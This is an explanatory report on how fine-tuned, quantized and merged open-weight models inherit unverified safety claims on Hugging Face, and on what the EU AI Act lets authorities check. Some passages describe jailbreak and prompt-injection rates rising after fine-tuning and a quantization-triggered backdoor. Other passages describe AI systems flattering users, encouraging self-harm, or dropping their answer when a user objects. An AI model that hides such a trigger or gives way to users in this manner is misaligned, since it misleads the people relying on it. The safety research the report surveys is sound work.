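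## Fine-tuned and repackaged copies of open-weight models

Unlike a reseller that serves a cheap model under an expensive name, which has to hide the switch, people who alter open-weight models mostly do it openly. They download the weights, change them and upload the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which the original licence usually allows. The problem is that claims about the original model spread to the altered one when an uploader copies the developer's model card or just keeps the developer's name in the title.

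### Family trees on Hugging Face

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, recorded all of the roughly 1.82 million public models on the site on 25 June 2025. They mapped which models derive from which, using a field where uploaders can name the parent model. About 31% of models had a recorded parent or descendant, and these accounted for 88% of all downloads. Of the 540,838 derivatives, 79% were fine-tunes, 19% were quantized copies and 2% were merges.

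The 49,648 models that had descendants made up under 3% of the total but accounted for 82% of downloads. Derivatives accounted for about 15%, and some models belong to both groups. Four in five model families have five members or fewer, while the largest, which descends from a small model in Alibaba's Qwen series, has 32,554.

The average chain from an original model to its last descendant has six steps, and the longest has 40. The average overstates how far a typical upload is from its original model, because a merged model is counted in a separate chain for each of its parents. Merges are only 2% of derivatives but are the main operation in 48.5% of the chains. Still, many chains are long, and a refusal rate measured on the original model in a six-step chain predates six alterations.

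### Parents that nobody recorded

A buyer can trace a derivative only if somebody recorded where it came from. Chen and colleagues checked these records by hand for a sample of 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generating models. Uploaders who named a parent were right 97% of the time, but they named none for 201 of the models, 79 of which did have one. The records therefore capture only about 69% of true parentage, so the 31% figure above is too low.

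If each step has a 69% chance of being on record, independently of the others, a model three steps from its original has only about a one-in-three chance of a fully documented lineage. The sample covers popular models, and records for obscure ones may well be worse.

Some of the gap is due to carelessness. Google, for example, left the parent off the page for gemma-2b-it, one of its own models. Other errors arise because the site's short list of relations has no label for converting a model to another file format. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, built a similar map from 760,460 models and found that some cards refer to other models too ambiguously to identify them.

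Software can recover some of the information that uploaders left out. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected 2.14 million model pages in October 2025 and read their free text and file names as well as the official field. They found just over a million links, nearly twice as many as Chen and colleagues. The site had grown by only about 18% in the meantime, so most of the difference probably comes from the method.

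No method helps when a model's page is blank. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) found that in June 2025 about 550,000 of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face offered no information beyond a name, and nearly 400,000 others were empty.

Recorded links between a model and its parent can also break. In the spring of 2025, users deleted about 127 parent models a week, which cut some 528 descendants off from their origins. A model's name doesn't reliably identify it either, because an uploader can replace the file and keep the name. Chen and colleagues found 145,445 models that changed substantively after release, but only 1,899 pages that used the field for pointing to a newer version. A safety result can therefore go out of date on the original developer's page before anyone copies the model.

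### What model cards say about safety

The best recent count of safety content in model cards is in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for words from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency. All but two models had a card, and 75% had some safety content by this measure.

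The 75% overstates how many cards would help a buyer. A word search doesn't separate test results from disclaimers, and Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no details of what was tested or when the safeguards failed. Most of those sections are unsupported claims at best. Popularity is no guide either, because download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered. The developer's identity mattered far more. Meta and Google wrote a good deal about safety, while the cards for Qwen models had much less.

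*Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) found a much lower share in an older count. Only 15–20% of cards had a section on risk, bias or safety by September 2023, up from 10% about three years earlier. This doesn't mean the share has since quadrupled, because Schölzel looked for headings, which is stricter than looking for words anywhere in the card, and included every model with at least three likes, not just the top 500.

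*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, an analysis of 1.86 million models, found that derivatives tend to have shorter model cards than their parents, with more templated and automatically generated text. Chen and colleagues also found gaps when they checked a sample of popular models by hand, of which 83% gave no performance figures and 28% had no licence.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who publish models on open platforms and found no clear norm on who should document bias or unsuitable uses. An original developer can't foresee what a fine-tuner will do, and a fine-tuner may assume that the original developer has covered safety. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but the confusion is consistent with the results of the large counts.

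Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on use for surveillance. Xu and colleagues followed the descendants of 1,916 such models and checked whether each one's public licence still carried a restriction. The share that did halved with every 1.31 steps from the original model. At that rate, about 59% of descendants still show a restriction after one step and 20% after three. By the seventh step, a reader could use public evidence to identify the applicable rules for only 9% of models.

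Use restrictions and safety results both spread through text that each uploader has to copy by hand. If an uploader leaves out a restriction, the next user doesn't learn of a rule that may still bind them. Copying a safety score is also a problem, because the next user then relies on a test of a different file. Requiring uploaders to copy the parent model's card in full would therefore preserve the licence restrictions but also spread the inherited safety claims further.

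### How much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made it widely known that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. The paper reports that common, harmless training data could have this effect on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, though harmful data weakened safety more. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics problems, computer code and a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative.

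Later findings are more mixed. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) covers light fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves most of the weights unchanged. Across all the models, it found no consistent effect on safety, which could hold steady, fall or improve. Only Google's Gemma model became significantly less safe on average, and Llama was the most stable.

Chen and colleagues compared popular uploads with their parent models and also found that light fine-tuning changed little. Among 16 such pairs, the success rate of jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) changed by between -9 and +1 percentage points. Among 19 pairs with full fine-tuning, the change ranged from -15 to +36 points, with a median of -3. They conclude that full fine-tuning often makes jailbreaks easier. The median doesn't support "often", but the 36-point rise shows that full fine-tuning can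 make a model much easier to jailbreak. Models were clearly more vulnerable after full fine-tuning to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over the model. The success rate of these attacks rose in every pair within the reported range, by a median of 22 points.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of a small Llama model, the kind a company might download, on a large set of harmful requests. They reported an average safety loss of 4.9 points out of 100 across eight models. One of the eight is the raw version from before Meta's safety training, which isn't a fine-tune of the safety-trained model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. The worst fine-tune lost 14 points, and one gained 6. In a second family, based on Qwen, the average safety score didn't fall.

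These are small models, and Han and Takahashi picked them by hand from the better-documented uploads, including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe. The results still suggest that a buyer who assumes a model has its parent's score will usually be off by a little and occasionally by a lot, and that the model card won't show which.

Models in the same family can also differ in safety even when they come from the same maker. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the Instruct version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers less often than the other variants. Image generators show the same pattern as chatbots. *SPQR* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning could bring back harmful output while picture quality held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only picture quality would have missed the problem.

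Small drops in safety scores are hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A two-point drop in one test run may therefore not reflect a real loss of safety.

### Quantizing and merging

Quantization can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests while the model still writes well, so the damage is easy to miss. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared answer quality with refusals across 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, quality fell little or not at all while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a small Llama model whose quality score rose by eight points.

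The method of rounding mattered more than the number of bits. Seven of 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, kept their quality but refused much less often. In copies using the common GGUF formats at four to eight bits, refusals changed by no more than three points when scored by an AI judge. A buyer can therefore learn very little about safety from a "4-bit" label. Kadadekar tested no model larger than about 7 billion weights, and AI models judged all the answers, though a second judge agreed with the first on 90% of them.

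Other results are less consistent. Chen and colleagues compared four models at several precisions and found little change at eight and four bits. Their paper contradicts itself on 2-bit copies. They write in the introduction that jailbreaks become easier at that level, but in the results they describe a sudden drop in successful jailbreaks for two of the models. Perhaps those two models were too damaged to give a coherent harmful answer. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), an audit of 66 quantized models found no method that was consistently safest. The same paper cites research in which an attacker prepared a model to behave well at full precision and badly once somebody quantized it. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a model that passes its tests but misbehaves when other people quantize it.

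Merging has the least predictable effect on a model's safety. In eight merges that Chen and colleagues tested, the merged model tended to match either its safest parent or its riskiest one, and rarely landed near their average. Eight cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a good reason not to estimate a merged model's safety by averaging its parents' scores.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines merges between a tuned model and the raw model it was tuned from. As the raw model's share of the merge grew, scores on a toxicity test fell towards the raw model's level. The paper calls the raw model the "Safety Floor" and argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the raw model. That is a fair answer to worries about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't help a school that installs the merged model because the model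 card describes its parent's safety training.

### One refusal rate, three alterations

Suppose the 97% refusal rate in the earlier example of an open-weight model came from a test in which the model refused 485 of 500 dangerous requests. Three strangers then alter the model in turn, and each copies the model card. The later rates are invented.

If a company fine-tunes the model on its customer-service transcripts, the 97% refusal rate applies only to the parent, and the new model's rate may differ. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting this kind of drift, calls the fine-tuner the party "best positioned" to measure it. That seems right, since the company has the model running and knows what it changed. If the true rate has dropped to 92%, the same 500 requests would produce about 460 refusals, too few to explain by chance. A drop to 95% would produce about 475,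 and chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of confirming a two-point drop, the company would have to test each model on about 1,500 requests.

Fine-tuning changes the file's hash (the cryptographic fingerprint described earlier), so everyone expects it not to match the developer's. After light fine-tuning, the company may upload only a small add-on that users load on top of the original weights. The original file still passes the hash check, which can give false reassurance, because the model behaves differently with the add-on loaded.

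Next, a hobbyist merges the company's model with one made for role-play, which refuses only 70% of the requests. The average of 92% and 70% is 81%, but the merges that Chen and colleagues tested suggest that the result will probably be closer to one parent or the other. Readers can't tell which from the 97% on the card. The hobbyist could run the test, but has no customers asking for it. The recorded parentage is useful only if it lists both parents. If it lists only the company's model, readers can't tell from the page that a role-play model was merged in.

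Finally, another user quantizes the merge to four bits so that it fits on a laptop. The refusal rate will probably stay close to the merge's if they use a GGUF format, but it might drop by tens of points if they use GPTQ. This copy is the easiest to re-test, because anyone with a decent laptop can run it. The file has a new hash again, but if the uploader states the software version and settings, somebody else can often repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A match would show that the uploader changed only the precision.

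| Upload | What the 97% still tells a reader | Who could re-test | What the file hash shows | What recorded parentage shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The measured refusal rate | Anyone | The file is the developer's | Nothing to record |
| Fine-tune | A rough guide, sometimes badly wrong | The company, or anyone who downloads it | The file changed, but not whether it got worse | The original, if the company named it |
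| Merge | Almost nothing | The hobbyist, or anyone | The same | Both parents, or misleadingly only one |
| 4-bit copy | Nothing useful | Anyone with a good laptop | Possibly that only the precision changed | The merge, which the reader must trace further back |

The person who downloads the last file sees a claim of 97% on the card. The file's hash matches the one on the same page, which proves that the download arrived intact.

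### Relisted chargers and re-uploaded models

After a hub such as Hugging Face takes down a model, anyone who downloaded it can upload it again for free. Dangerous products also came back on online marketplaces, but less easily, because a seller of bad chargers eventually runs out of stock and has to pay for more.

Unlike masks, weights also don't wear out or get used up. A model released in 2024 works as well today as it did then.

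*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way because it had released the model's weights to the public. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had discovered a serious fault after two months, there would already have been about 6 million downloads. Some would be repeats, but no company could reach all the copies.

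An online marketplace has to recognise a returning toy from its photographs, but a model hub receives the actual file, so it can compute the hash of every upload and automatically block exact copies of a withdrawn model. The hub also holds records of model families, so a fault in a parent model could trigger a warning on its descendants the same day, though at the 69% rate it would miss about a third of the direct ones. A hub may also be able to notify the accounts that downloaded a model, much as toy campaigners want Amazon to write to families.

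The hub can track only the models on its own site. Other sites also host models, and a company that fine-tunes a model for internal use never uploads it anywhere. An altered copy also has a new hash, so it cannot be matched to the original by hash.

A market surveillance authority would also have to decide which models to remove. Casper and colleagues found thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and many of their makers advertise this. Models advertised this way may do harm, but their labels are accurate. A model that has accidentally lost half of its refusals and still displays its parent model's score is more likely to end up in a homework app.

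Xu and colleagues simulated changes to a hub's licence rules. Rules that let an unlabelled model inherit its ancestors' terms made no difference until the hub enforced them on more than half of the unlabelled models, because many families have no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. With 75% enforcement, readers could trace the terms through about 20 steps on average, up from seven today.

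The equivalent for safety results would be a required field stating whether anyone has tested this exact file. If the uploader left it blank, the page would show "untested". This default matters because a safety score, unlike a licence, shouldn't pass from a parent model to its derivative unless somebody has measured it again.

### Checking only the most downloaded models

No hub could examine every upload closely, so it would make sense to start with the most used models. These are easy to find because a public record of weekly downloads for 851,000 models up to August 2025 was released with *Economies of Open Intelligence*. When Chen and colleagues divided each chain into thirds, models in the first third averaged about 469,000 downloads and those in the last third about 1,000. Testing the parent models would cover 82% of downloads with under 3% of the models.

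Testing a hub's most popular models would mostly re-test models that their developers had already tested. It would find few of the inherited claims, because those appear on the derivatives. Derivatives had about 270 million downloads in the data that Chen and colleagues collected. If a hub tested the most popular 1% of them, about 5,400 models, and these accounted for a hypothetical 80% of the downloads, the untested derivatives would still have had 54 million.

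Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people depend on a model. An app maker may download a fine-tune once and serve it to a million pupils, while a researcher's script fetches the same file every night. A new upload has no downloads, so a list of popular models is always slow to include new ones. The hub would improve the list by adding models that known apps and hosting companies use, if those companies were willing to name them.

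Testing every new derivative may be more practical than it sounds. In the spring of 2025, users added about 7,400 recorded derivatives a week. If a safety test took one hour on one machine, about 45 machines running day and night could keep up. Large models need more hardware and many uploads aren't chatbots, so the real number of machines could be quite different, but testing would still be far more practical than opening billions of parcels.

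Running the tests properly would be harder than paying for the machines. About a third of popular text models that need a prompt template don't publish one, and a faulty template can ruin a model's results, as it did in the vLLM case. A single set of English requests would also miss failures in other languages. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), which studies harmless fine-tuning in several languages, calls such training "the default use of an open model", so the hub would be testing ordinary practice and would have to expect many small, ambiguous changes.

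### What outsiders can do with the weights

Nearly everything known about these failures comes from people who could test the models without permission. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, could run dozens of copies side by side because the files were public. Open weights also let a sceptic repeat a test years later on exactly the same file, whereas outsiders usually can't test a closed model after the company replaces it. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

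Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent the problem either. The 2023 experiments included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without holding the weights. OpenAI could monitor that service and close it, but outsiders can't examine a private fine-tune of a closed model at all, so they can't disprove any claim it inherits from the original model.

The right to test a model matters less if nobody uses it. Chen and colleagues interviewed two model developers at large technology companies, who said that most users can't afford to run the benchmarks and see little immediate reason to. When volunteers run them, the results appear in papers that few downloaders read, while the copied model card stays next to the download button.

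A hub could narrow that gap fairly easily by publishing outside test results on the model's page and tying each one to the hash of the tested file. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest showing risk scores next to the download count. A result tied to a hash would appear on every exact copy, whoever uploaded it, but not on copies with changed weights.

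## What authorities can check under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, public authorities will be able to demand a company's training data and order a product off the market across Europe. A model hub can do neither, though it could show test results next to its download buttons without any new law. The Act has applied in stages since February 2025, but its heaviest duties, those for "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet.

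Stand-alone systems count as high-risk if their makers intend them for certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI either has a safety role or is itself the product.

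Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Stand-alone systems must meet them from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the change, with 174 abstentions. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems.

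### What "AI Act compliant" can mean before December 2027

Some duties already apply. The Act has banned certain practices, such as reading employees' emotions at work, since February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that since 2 August 2026 companies have also had to tell people about certain uses of AI and mark AI-generated content. Companies had until 2 December to add the marking to systems already on sale. On the same day, a ban took effect on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

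A company that runs a customer-service chatbot can claim to be "AI Act compliant", meaning mainly that the chatbot tells people they are talking to a machine. The same claim about software that ranks job applicants can mean only that the company has prepared for high-risk duties that don't bind it yet. Even if the company has prepared well, the claim is unsupported unless it shows its documents.

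A CE mark on an AI device is currently no evidence that the AI meets the Act's high-risk requirements, because the mark refers to other laws, on matters such as electrical safety and radio equipment.

A claim to comply with the Act will stay ambiguous after 2027 because of an exemption for older systems. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that signs up its first customer in November 2027 could sell the same design to thousands of others without an assessment and truthfully say that it complies with the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must meet the requirements by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that updates its model every few months should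 lose the exemption fairly soon, but only if somebody notices the changes and judges them significant.

### From technical file to CE mark

The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" for a business that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, such as a Dutch company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The provider's role is much like that of a charger's manufacturer.

If the company launches its software after the duties start, it must first compile a technical file showing how it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, information for customers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Under a procedure called internal control, the company's own staff then check its quality management, compare the file with the requirements, and confirm that the system's development matches the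 file.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which must be machine-readable and kept for ten years, according to the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. It also adds a CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the software digitally, and registers the system in an EU database, but no outsider has to look at the software at any point.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight high-risk areas must use internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body. A credit-scoring company, for example, would have no official way to get a notified body's approval. It could still buy a voluntary certificate, so a market for AI certificates like the ones ECM sold for masks could easily develop.

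Biometric systems are a partial exception. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, technical standards the EU recognises as a way to meet a law, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If those standards don't exist, or the provider has followed only some of them, a notified body must examine its quality management and technical file. More biometric systems would therefore get an outside check while the standards were delayed.

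| System | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants, scoring credit, grading exams | None |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | Only if the provider chooses one |
| Biometric system without such standards | Notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | Market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whatever the law on that product requires |

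For police systems, the authority that approved a system may later have to investigate it, which is an awkward position to be in.

The Act's list includes only three types of biometric system: remote identification, sorting people into categories, and emotion recognition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines remote identification as recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. IntelliVision's software, which opened a door for a resident who stood in front of a panel, would probably not qualify, whatever its error rates for different groups.

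Under the amended Act, adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't in itself mean the manufacturer needs an outside assessment. If a product law lets manufacturers declare compliance themselves after following harmonised standards, they still can, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. A talking bear like Kumma is harder to classify. AI that only assists a user isn't a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, and the AI in a bear that tells users where to find kitchen knives could fit either description.

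### What an inspector can see and test

Suppose a rejected applicant in 2028 suspects that the Dutch software favors men. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements.

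According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, inspectors get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test it, if necessary through a remote connection. This is much more than they get in product inspection, where the file usually contains only test results. An inspector with Workado's test data would have seen at once that it consisted of research abstracts. But AI detectors aren't high-risk unless they serve a listed use, such as monitoring students for cheating in exams, so inspectors would often have no right to that data.

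An authority can get source code only if it gives reasons for its request, shows that it needs the code to assess conformity, and has found that tests based on the provider's data and documents are not enough. The source-code provision doesn't mention model weights. An inspector who wants a private copy of the model, for example to check that the provider hasn't replaced it, would have to rely on the general powers in the 2019 market surveillance law, which also applies to AI.

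The AI Act also lets inspectors make undercover purchases remotely. In the Dutch case, an inspector could open an ordinary customer account and submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. If the software had no preference, it would favour the man in about half the pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 in more than a third of tests with 100 pairs, but a split at least as uneven as 550 to 450 in fewer than one in 500 tests with 1,000 pairs. The provider might not know about the test, so it would have no reason to treat the account differently.

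If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the provider gets at most 15 working days, and its correction must cover every affected system in the EU. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban the system on its national market and notify the other countries. The ban counts as justified if neither the other countries nor the Commission object within three months, or within 30 days for a prohibited practice. Recalling a system can mean disabling it, but this won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

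Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000 for most breaches. A false declaration of conformity would breach the provider's duties and fall under the limit of €15 million or 3%. A vague claim of compliance in an advertisement might not breach the Act, in which case authorities would have to use ordinary law against misleading advertising.

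The Act has a simpler procedure for faults in the paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists them, including a missing or improper CE mark, a missing or incorrect declaration, and a failure to register. The authority tells the provider to fix the fault and can restrict the system or have it withdrawn if the fault persists. An inspector could find most of these faults at a desk within an hour, so they will probably make up many of the early cases.

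Another procedure covers providers who wrongly class their systems as not high-risk. The Act lets a provider class a system in one of the eight areas as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a minor preparatory task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, authorities may use the register to choose which systems to check, and a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules faces a fine.

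The Omnibus made these checks slightly harder by removing two items from the registration form, including a short summary of why the system isn't high-risk. An authority can still ask for the full reasoning, but it must first choose which system to examine. Researchers and rejected applicants can't demand the reasoning.

Until December 2027, authorities can do little under the EU AI Act about software that ranks applicants. An authority that receives a complaint today can check whether the software uses a banned practice, but most of the requirements it would test the software against don't apply yet. Data protection and equality laws do apply, but other authorities usually enforce them.

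### National authorities and the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as a base for other companies' products. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished applications. The Omnibus gave the Office exclusive responsibility for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and for systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in its group. The rule for systems built by the developer or its group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, police, border authorities, financial institutions and courts.

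The AI Office supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT. If a Dutch company builds software on an OpenAI model, a Dutch authority supervises the software, while the AI Office remains responsible for the model. The national financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring system, and the authority that checks toys oversees a talking toy bear.

For the systems it supervises, the Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, preserve documents, and admit inspectors to their premises. It can appoint outside experts and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. It must publish its decisions and name the companies, so buyers can see them. The Act also gives it separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models and request documents about them. METR, by comparison, could review Anthropic's risk report using only material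 that Anthropic agreed to share.

A national authority that suspects a fault in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. By comparison, FoloToy withdrew its bear and put it back on sale within two weeks.

### Who answers for a modified model

The AI Act treats a modified system differently from a modified model. For a high-risk system, the test is whether somebody has made a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

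According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts their own brand on one or turns an ordinary system into one becomes its provider. The new provider needs a new assessment, and the old provider must hand over documents, explain known limitations and allow technical access for testing. Since the Omnibus, a refusal can lead to a fine. The old provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so many companies will probably add such a statement to their terms.

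A provider whose system keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes it described in advance in its technical file. The limits of this exception are unsettled, and a provider could describe its future updates so broadly that almost nothing counts as unplanned. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

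The Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after somebody fine-tunes it, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. They are then responsible only for the modification.

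Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold, which is a third of what the original training took. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations, so the computation for a model of fixed size depends only on the amount of text. If a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts might use 30 million, or 0.0006% of that. If the company doesn't know how much computation the original training took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 operations, which is about 700 billion tokens for this model.

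Quantizing or merging a model takes almost no computation, but some quantized models in Kadadekar's tests refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals. The compute threshold is therefore a very poor measure of safety, though a company can calculate in minutes whether it has crossed it. A safety-based rule would require testing every altered model and would make hobbyists responsible for documents they could not write.

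The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from most documentation duties, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

| What somebody does | Becomes provider of the model? | Becomes provider of a high-risk system? |
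|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model on 30 million tokens and uploads it | No | No, unless they offer it for a high-risk use |
| Quantizes or merges models | No | No, with the same exception |
| Retrains a model with over a third of the original computation | Yes, for the changes | No, with the same exception |
| Builds software for ranking applicants on the fine-tuned model | No | Yes |
| Sells another company's ranking software under their own brand | No | Yes |

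Under these rules, nearly everyone in the chain of altered models described earlier has no duty to re-test. The customer-service company doesn't become the model's provider, and when it runs the model as a chatbot, its main duty is to tell customers they are talking to a machine. The hobbyist and the user who quantizes the merged model have no duty to correct the 97% refusal rate on the card.

The app maker's homework helper would probably become high-risk if it started grading pupils in a way that affects their schooling. The app maker would then need its own evidence of the finished system's accuracy and robustness, and a copied model card would not be enough. It would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier, because the exception for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. Nobody has explained how a company could get that agreement from an uploader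 it doesn't know on Hugging Face.

### How many authorities are ready

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities for AI. A country with several must also choose one as its single point of contact. In April 2026, the Commission's page listed contacts for eight of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The national decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were not yet final.

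Published counts of "ready" countries differ because they use different criteria. From this list alone, someone could count five countries or eight, depending on how they treat pending decisions. Including draft laws would raise the count, and requiring that inspectors have started work would lower it. Official lists also lag behind national decisions. Denmark passed a law naming its authorities in 2025 but still had only a dash next to its name. A country may also have named the office that appoints notified bodies but not the one that inspects AI systems.

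The eight contacts are very different kinds of organisation. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, and Luxembourg its data protection commission. Ireland listed a minister, and Spain has a dedicated AI agency. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose their communications regulators. A complaint about biased hiring software would therefore go first to a privacy regulator in Luxembourg but to a communications regulator in Cyprus, although either may pass it to a more suitable authority.

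The Commission's list gives no staff numbers or budgets. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to have "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but the text gives no figure.

A small staff could still cover a fair share of the market, because there are far fewer AI systems than parcels. Suppose the EU has 20,000 stand-alone high-risk systems, and each of the 27 member states has ten inspectors who each complete four full evaluations a year. They would evaluate 1,080 systems a year, or about 5% of the total, which is more than 600 times the share of imports that customs officers checked in 2024. The inputs are invented, but the estimate suggests that expertise will limit AI inspections more than volume will, since an inspector who can't analyse a data set gains little from access to it.

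### Online compliance checkers

Companies that can't afford a lawyer often turn to online tools that ask about an AI system and report which parts of the Act apply. One of them had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12 of the more popular ones. The researchers ran six invented cases, from software that screens CVs to a spam filter, through the eight tools that work as questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

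The tools are better at sorting systems into categories than at explaining what to do next. Ten of the 12 covered the banned practices and the definition of high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the main requirements for the technical file, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and three covered registration. The Commission's own tool was among those that left out all the technical requirements. Several of the tools, though, are presented only as a way to identify a system's risk category.

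Some tools assigned the wrong risk category. One treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places, so a company with a lawful system had to give a false answer to continue. A chatbot built on OpenAI's technology classed the same system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

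None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A company can therefore repeat the questionnaire until it gets the result it wants, and Tao and colleagues warn that this could allow a high-risk system to be labelled harmless. Some tools also return a compliance score, which may be based only on the company's own answers.

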